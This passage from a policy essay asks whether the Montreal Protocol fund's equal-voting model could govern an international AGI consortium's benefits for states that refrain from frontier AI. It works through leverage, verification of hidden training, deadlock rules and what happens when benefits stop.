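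The same essay suggests ways to make promises more believable. The two sides could move in small steps that each can reverse, or a third party could hold valuable assets that a state forfeits if it cheats. These methods might stop working if one country came close to having AI so powerful that no penalty could hurt it. Concern for its reputation might not restrain it either. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that reputation matters most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with the others, which is uncertain.

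### No proposal with equal votes

None of these proposals gives states that refrain from building AGI as much voting power as the states that build it, and no other published plan for an AGI consortium appears to do so.

Some authors want poorer countries to have more influence. Dennis and colleagues call for "Sharing Governance" as a benefit in its own right, but do not propose a voting rule. According to a UN count they cite, 118 countries took part in none of seven recent AI governance initiatives, and only the G7 countries took part in all seven. Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, suggests separating votes from financial contributions to give developing countries a larger role. His example is CERN, the European physics laboratory, where each member has one vote regardless of how much it pays. Countries outside the organization would still have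 no vote under this rule.

Forethought opposes giving each country one vote. Its *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first AGI project becomes so powerful that it in effect governs the world. It argues that the countries in the project should have fixed voting power, and that other countries should receive major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty.

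Forethought's survey of voting rules in 18 organizations leaves out the ozone fund but includes some bodies with similar rules. The World Bank's investment insurance agency adjusts votes so that developed and developing countries have equal totals. Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poor countries, gives donors and developing countries five board seats each. The council of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, makes most important decisions by a two-thirds vote of its members, with a majority in each of several groups of states. According to Forethought, the United States wanted votes weighted by each country's stake and refused to join the Authority.

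## Whether equal control would fit an AGI consortium

Equal control would fit a fund for non-members better than an AGI consortium as a whole. It would matter most in deciding whether a state had kept its promise not to build frontier AI, because all the state's other benefits would depend on that decision.

No published plan gives non-members equal votes, so this section considers invented designs that apply the ozone fund's voting rule to Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI". Claims about how these designs would work are inferences unless credited to a named source.

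The table compares the ozone bargain with an AGI bargain. It separates China, which already builds advanced AI, from the many states that do not.

| Condition | Ozone treaty | AGI deal with China | AGI deal with a state that has no frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the recipient refuse and do serious harm? | Yes, if it was a large producer | Yes | Hardly, for now |
| Do the payers restrain themselves too? | Yes, and they stopped first | Only if the members agree to stop | No |
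| Can anyone calculate the cost of restraint? | Yes, factory by factory | Only very roughly | Close to zero now, unknown later |
| Can others detect a breach? | Yes, though it may take years | In part, with inspections | In part, with inspections |
| Can the payers take the benefit back? | No, once the factory has its machines | Access yes, past payments no | Access yes, past payments no |

### Who could refuse

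In 1990 China and India could make CFCs whether or not they joined the treaty. China could likewise keep building advanced AI outside a consortium. In July 2026 *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* put the American lead over China at around seven months.

The gap is smaller for the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them with closed models, which users can reach only through the companies that own them. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI found a longer average gap of four months since January 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found a wider gap for cybersecurity. AI companies may also have stronger models that they have not released.

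Even so, China is close enough behind that its refusal could spoil the consortium's plans. Forethought wants the project to have a large enough lead to pause for a few months at dangerous moments, and a rival three to seven months behind could use such a pause to catch up.

China would probably want more for its consent than a share in running a fund. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that China could halt its program without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the deal. The ability to restart would protect China better than a few seats on a board.

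Most other states have no frontier AI, and the consortium would lose little today if one of them refused to join. They can use China's open models but cannot make the next ones, so they would lose their best alternative if China joined the consortium and stopped releasing models. The fund that China and India held out for in London went on to pay every developing country that qualified. An AGI consortium could instead win China's agreement with benefits that other states would not receive. States without frontier AI would therefore do best to bargain alongside China before it signs.

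Countries that could not build AGI do have some leverage. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that smuggled chips and states that refuse tracking could make limits on AI training unenforceable. The consortium would therefore need these countries' help. Some also have large markets. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) note that India was OpenAI's second-largest market and might use this to demand better terms. But if India closed its market, its own people and companies would lose the products, so the threat is weaker than a threat to keep a profitable CFC plant open.

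Small states' leverage could also grow quickly. A 100-day training run at Forethought's limit would need about 290,000 H100 chips today. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, about 1,200 of the same chips could match that run five years from now. At the fastest rate, about 80 could match it two years from now. The consortium would have much more capable models by then, but a model that is dangerous today would still be dangerous if a small state could train it.

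India's CFC use was also small in 1990, and the existing members worried that it would grow. India could wait because the treaty depended more on its cooperation each year. But if a state waits five years for leverage over AI, the consortium may already have built AGI and no longer need that state's cooperation.

### What promised access is worth

Open models also reduce what the consortium can expect in return for access to its own. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could share models one to three generations behind its best. Suppose the consortium offers non-members a six-month-old model, while the best open model matches a three-month-old closed one. A country that can run the open model gains little from the offer, and it keeps the open model even if it falls out with the consortium.

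The offer is worth more to a country with few chips, because it cannot easily run a large model itself. Dennis and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that moderate use of one leading model cost about $18 a month, or 9 percent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. Prices were falling fast, but cheap access could still help many people who would otherwise go without.

The consortium's offer might also become more valuable if its rules stopped Chinese companies from training new open models. The three-month gap would then widen every month, and non-members would need the consortium's models more. Stauffacher (2026) argues in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* that most nations will reject limits if the countries that already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder". He wants development banks to pay for open models as public goods, and gives Switzerland's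 Apertus as an example. A fund under equal control could pay for open models below the danger threshold, giving recipients models that the consortium could not switch off.

### Members that keep building

Under the ozone treaty, the industrialized countries gave up CFCs before the developing countries did. A developing country that closed its CFC plants protected the ozone layer for everyone without giving the donors any new power over itself. Under an AGI deal, each state that refrains from building AGI extends the lead of the states that continue. That state also gives up a possible industry and a means of defending itself against whatever the consortium builds.

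The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is closer to this arrangement. Five states kept their nuclear weapons while the others promised not to acquire any, and Article IV promised them help with peaceful nuclear technology. Stauffacher writes that much of the developing world thinks this promise was poorly kept, and concludes that access to AI would have to be "real, funded, and early". Dennis and colleagues add that the inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states has become more contentious over time.

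A deal in which the leading states also stopped would resemble the ozone treaty more closely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent the development of superhuman AI, has drafted one. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the United States and China would both stop large training runs and govern the agreement through a council that acts only unanimously. The two countries would have equal control, but they are rivals with similar power and would have identical duties. Other states could join without gaining a vote on the council.

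Money can compensate a country for a lost industry, but hardly for a loss of security. An equal vote on how money is spent would therefore address less of what a country outside the consortium gives up than it did under the Montreal Protocol.

### A cost that nobody can calculate

The ozone fund's staff can check the price of a machine and the cost of a refrigerant, but nobody can check the value of an AI industry that does not exist yet. If a country stops a company that has a 5 percent chance of becoming worth $200 billion, the country gives up $10 billion on average. If the chance is 20 percent, it gives up $40 billion, and no inspection of the company could show which figure is right.

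Payments based on what each state gives up would also reward states for having more to give up. *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that states might speed up their AI programs to gain bargaining power if they expected payment for slowing down. Some developing countries increased their CFC use in the years that set their baselines, but their larger baselines did far less lasting harm than a new frontier AI program might.

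Forethought avoids this problem by dividing the non-members' equity partly in equal shares and partly by population. This is much simpler, but it leaves a board with less to decide. The ozone fund's Committee spends most of its time on cost limits and individual projects, where equal votes affect who gets what. If a formula sets every country's share, the board mainly has to decide which countries qualify.

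### Finding a breach and punishing it

Air samples revealed the illegal production of CFC-11 about six years after emissions began to rise. The delay did little lasting damage to the ozone layer. A secret AI program could do far more harm in six years, and a training run leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere.

Inspectors would have to look for the hardware instead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several ways to find hidden data centers, including satellite and infrared images, records from suppliers of specialized components, and visits to suspicious sites. Barnett notes that most AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centers, which makes the search easier. But a state could evade a limit by dividing one large training run among many small sites, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Better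 algorithms would make those small sites more capable each year.

Inspections would therefore produce disputed evidence more often than the ozone treaty's trade and production data do, and somebody would have to judge that evidence. Inspections also wouldn't stop a state from breaking the rules openly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on sanctions and other enforcement for that case.

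The consortium could punish a breach much faster than the ozone fund can. A factory keeps the machines it has received even if the fund stops paying its government, but the consortium could cut off a country's access to its models within minutes. *Sharing the AI Windfall* observes that a benefit requires a more credible promise when the provider can easily revoke it. Non-members would therefore need more protection against arbitrary punishment than the ozone fund's recipients have needed.

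### Equal votes over the whole project

The most ambitious design would replace the weighted voting in Forethought's plan with a board of seven consortium members and seven non-members. Major decisions, such as which company builds AGI and when to deploy a model, would need ten votes, including at least four from each group. Four non-members could block the deployment of a system that threatened them.

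The United States would almost certainly refuse equal control. Forethought doubts that it would accept a minority of the votes. An article in Lawfare similarly argues that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have little reason to give an international body much control, because they dominate the supply of AI hardware.

The United States also opposed the ozone fund before accepting it, which a supporter of equal votes could cite as a precedent. But that fund was small and run largely through existing agencies, whereas equal votes in an AGI consortium would require the United States to share control of AGI. It might do so to persuade China to stop an advanced program, as *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests, but it has little reason to make the same offer to 150 states that have no program to stop.

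Vetoes could also slow urgent safety decisions. The ozone fund's Committee took eight years to agree on its rules for HFCs, but a consortium might have only days to decide whether to stop a dangerous training run. MIRI's draft deals with this by letting the head of a technical body change key limits immediately, for up to 30 days, without the council's approval. A consortium could give its safety staff a similar power to stop a run.

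That solves the problem of speed but doesn't settle what happens on the thirty-first day if the board cannot agree. If the run resumes automatically, any four consortium members can restart it by voting against a longer stop. If it stays stopped until the board votes to resume, any four non-members can hold up the whole project. The second rule is safer if the danger is real, but it gives non-members a reason to exaggerate dangers to win other concessions, and the states that had invested in the run would strongly oppose it.

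China's position makes this design still harder. If China stayed outside the consortium and took one of the non-members' seats, it would need only three allies to stop its main competitor from deploying a model. If it joined the consortium, the non-members would lose their strongest state, and the gap in power between the two groups would widen while their votes stayed equal.

### Equal votes over a benefits fund

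The United States would have to give up much less if it shared control only of a benefits fund. Forethought's proposal already reserves 10 percent of the equity for states in good standing, so the founders would lose little more by giving those states a share of control over its use.

Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026), in *Financing the AI Triad*, propose something close to this for a different purpose, helping poorer countries build their own data, algorithms and computing power. A "parity board" and independent experts would review each country's proposal, and no contributor would hold more than 20 percent of the votes. Approved projects would usually get a year of funding at first, and more if they made progress. Velasco and colleagues based these ideas on a comparison of nine international funds and acknowledge that nobody has tested them for AI.

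The ozone fund's main weakness is that donors decide how much money it has. A fund that owned shares in the AGI consortium could avoid this, because it would not have to ask for contributions every three years. But owning shares does not guarantee an income. Suppose the fund owns 10 percent of a consortium that makes $300 billion a year in profit. If the consortium pays half its profits to shareholders, the fund gets $15 billion. If the United States uses its majority to spend all the profits on new data centers, the fund gets nothing, and its board has no money to divide.

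The founding treaty would therefore need to set a minimum payment and forbid the founders to change it alone. It would also help to have a reserve, which Velasco and colleagues recommend be large enough to cover 12 months of planned spending. The fund could then keep paying through a year-long dispute. With both protections, recipients would have more secure funding than the ozone fund has ever provided.

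Recipient states would still have no control over AGI. The board could spend its $15 billion perfectly while the consortium deployed systems that ruined the recipients' largest industries, so a fund is no substitute for influence over the project. The ozone fund's Committee did not control donor countries' industries either, but the treaty required donors to end their own use of CFCs, and changing those limits needed the consent of both the donor and recipient groups. A fund for non-members would also need binding limits on the consortium's conduct. Forethought's draft includes a promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty, but the founders could remove it without any non-member's vote.

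A fund is also likely to come under the most pressure when AI is most important strategically, which is when Dennis and colleagues expect benefit sharing to be most contentious. The founders might accept equal votes over a few billion dollars now but regret it once the same 10 percent was worth as much as a large country's economy.

### Equal votes over good standing

Equal votes would be easiest to justify for deciding whether a non-member had kept its promise, because the consortium's members would otherwise judge a case in which they had a commercial and military interest. The board that decided these cases could also control the training limit, which the consortium could otherwise lower whenever it liked.

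Suppose the consortium's analysts conclude that a non-member has secretly trained a model above the limit, and the seven consortium members on a board of fourteen propose to end that state's benefits. If three non-members vote with them, the proposal gets the ten votes it needs but fails because it lacks a majority of the non-members. Four non-members can therefore protect the accused state, even if the other ten board members are certain it cheated.

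Barring an accused state from voting on its own case would make conviction harder, even though the rule seems fair. If the state holds one of the non-members' seven seats, only six non-members would vote. A majority would still be four, so three non-members could block the proposal instead of four. A substitute from another non-member state would avoid this by keeping seven non-members voting.

Non-members might shield a violator because they sympathized with it, feared it or expected to face a similar charge themselves. But they would also have reasons to convict, since a secret program that went wrong would harm them too, and a state that cheated might gain power over its neighbors. The ozone fund's recipients have not always protected each other, since the Committee refused to pay China for converting one halon plant while China was building others.

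Money could even make them too willing to suspend one another, because half the non-members' equity is divided by population. If the non-members had six billion people in total, India would have nearly a quarter of that half. Removing India would raise every other country's population-based share by almost a third, while removing a country of 60 million people would raise it by about 1 percent. Large states would therefore have reason to fear a vote by small ones. The board could remove this incentive by holding a suspended state's share in a separate account instead of dividing it among the others.

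### When neither side can win a vote

The rule for deadlock matters as much as the number of votes. Benefits could continue until the board votes to revoke them, or the board could have to approve each payment. The table shows the results under each rule, assuming that every board member votes and would vote the same way under both.

| Consortium members who want to stop benefits | Non-members who want to stop benefits | Result if benefits continue until revoked | Result if each payment needs approval |
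|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 | Stop | Stop |
| 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 | Continue | Stop |
| 4 of 7 | 0 of 7 | Continue | Stop |
| 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 | Continue | Stop |
| 3 of 7 | 0 of 7 | Continue | Continue |

If each payment needs approval, four consortium members can cut off a state that the other ten board members consider innocent. Four non-members can likewise keep payments going to a state that the other ten consider guilty if benefits continue until revoked. With seven board members in each group, there are 64 combinations of votes, counting only how many in each group vote each way. In 38 of them neither side can carry its proposal, so the outcome depends on what happens without a decision. The 64 combinations are not equally likely, but a board that divides along group lines will often produce one of the 38.

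Most of what the ozone fund does requires the Committee's approval, including the release of each installment of a country's money. Waiting for approval has been tolerable because a late payment delays a factory's conversion by a few months, and the country's legal deadline may still be years away. A country that runs its hospitals on the consortium's models would find it harder to wait for the next meeting.

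The best rule may depend on the benefit. Access to models could continue until the board revoked it, because a hospital could not get back the months it spent without them. Disputed money could go into an account that neither side controls. If the board cleared the country, the country would receive the money with interest, so the delay would harm it much less than losing access to models would.

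A board could also base the default on an independent panel's finding. The panel, with members chosen equally by the two groups, would first examine the charge. Benefits would stop if it found a breach and continue if it did not, unless the board voted otherwise. Neither group could then win just by blocking a vote, and four non-members could no longer protect a state against clear evidence. The ozone treaty already separates judgments about compliance from decisions about money.

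Such a panel would have to work quickly. The ozone treaty normally gives an accused government three months to reply, while MIRI's draft gives it five days. Five days might be enough to explain unusual electricity use, but not to prove what thousands of chips were doing last year. Cutting off new chips but leaving other benefits in place during an inquiry would limit the danger without punishing the country before a judgment.

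### Whether restraint should end when benefits stop

If a non-member had to refrain from building frontier AI whether or not the consortium provided benefits, the consortium could stop providing them at no risk. One answer is to let a country build frontier AI if its benefits stop. The Montreal Protocol makes compliance only partly conditional on funding, because a developing country that receives too little money must still do everything practicable to comply.

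A conditional promise would be far more dangerous for AI, because a dispute over one year's payments could leave the world with a permanent threat. A country can close a CFC plant again after a dispute, but it cannot reliably undo the training of a model. Barnett argues that other states could never be sure the country had deleted every copy. The files for a leading open model take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Running a frontier model takes only a few chips, although training it may take 10,000 to 100,000.

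The danger would also grow during the agreement, even if everyone obeyed it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) modeled a pause in which a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop advancing their AI. Both keep acquiring chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. The follower needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen position if it breaks the pause on the first day, but only 5.74 months if it waits two years.

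The leader therefore has less and less time to notice and respond. In Gan's example, voluntary cooperation stops being worthwhile for at least one side after 18.9 months, when the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period of cooperation to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. The exact figures depend on an invented scenario and assumed costs, and they describe a pause by both sides, whereas the consortium would normally keep building. But if non-members could accumulate chips while they kept a promise to refrain, they could run a much faster program if the promise lapsed in its fifth year than if it lapsed in its first.

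A waiting period would reduce the risk, though its length is hard to choose. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken so far. MIRI's draft requires 12 months, during which the other parties may ensure that the departing state cannot build superhuman AI. That would be safer, but threatening to leave would give a state little leverage if it had to lose its capacity to build such AI first.

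Some states might also want their benefits to stop. A government that had decided to build frontier AI could commit a minor breach, lose its benefits and then claim it was free to train whatever it liked. The duty should therefore never lapse because of a state's own violation. Even with that exception, the parties could disagree about who broke the deal first. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the United Nations still does not recognize North Korea's announced withdrawal from the NPT as legitimate.

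Release from the promise would also give the most leverage to China, whose return to frontier training would be the most dangerous. China could use permission to build AGI immediately. A country with no chips or engineers would gain almost nothing from that permission, so the consortium could stop paying it without much fear.

A better penalty for non-payment would fall on the consortium. Its members could deposit several years of benefits with a neutral institution, which would pay them out automatically if the consortium stopped paying without a finding of breach. Non-members could also regain lesser freedoms, such as the right to trade in AI products with states outside the deal, while the ban on the most dangerous training stayed in force. The consortium might have to suspend new deployments until it resumed payment, which would give it a reason to settle quickly.

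All these penalties require an institution that can impose them on the United States and its partners. Even if one existed, forfeiting a deposit would do little to deter a consortium whose AI could earn the same sum in a week. The protections would work best early on, while the members still needed other countries' chips, markets and cooperation.

### Equal seats and an unequal bargain

Some critics would object to the whole arrangement, however the board voted. Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that AI benefit sharing is likely to strengthen the United States and China, and that "sharing" can be another form of dependency. They cite global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic resources for research without getting fair access to the resulting products. International promises about outer space have also done little to help poorer countries use space technology. On this view, the leading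 states could use AI as they have used foreign aid, to win allies against each other.

Equal seats might make such a deal look fairer than it is. A consortium could point to the seven non-members on its benefits board whenever anyone complained that a few countries controlled AGI. Governments that had accepted the seats might find it harder to demand more. The seats would also go to governments, which might spend the money on themselves or on surveillance, and equal votes between states would not help the people those states govern.

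The complaint about exclusion has some basis in current practice. *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), from the South Centre, an organization of developing countries, says the many recent high-level meetings on AI have helped to marginalize many developing countries' priorities. Wiaterek and Snoeij want these countries to organize among themselves and work out what they could demand, instead of waiting for an offer.

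A non-member could accept much of this objection and still prefer equal seats to none, because refusing them would not stop the consortium from building AGI and would leave its members to judge every dispute alone. But the objection does help to show what powers the board would need to be useful. The seats could protect a state if four non-members were able to stop the consortium from cutting it off without good evidence. If they could only advise, or divide whatever money the founders chose to release, the critics would be right that the consortium was gaining legitimacy while giving up little control.
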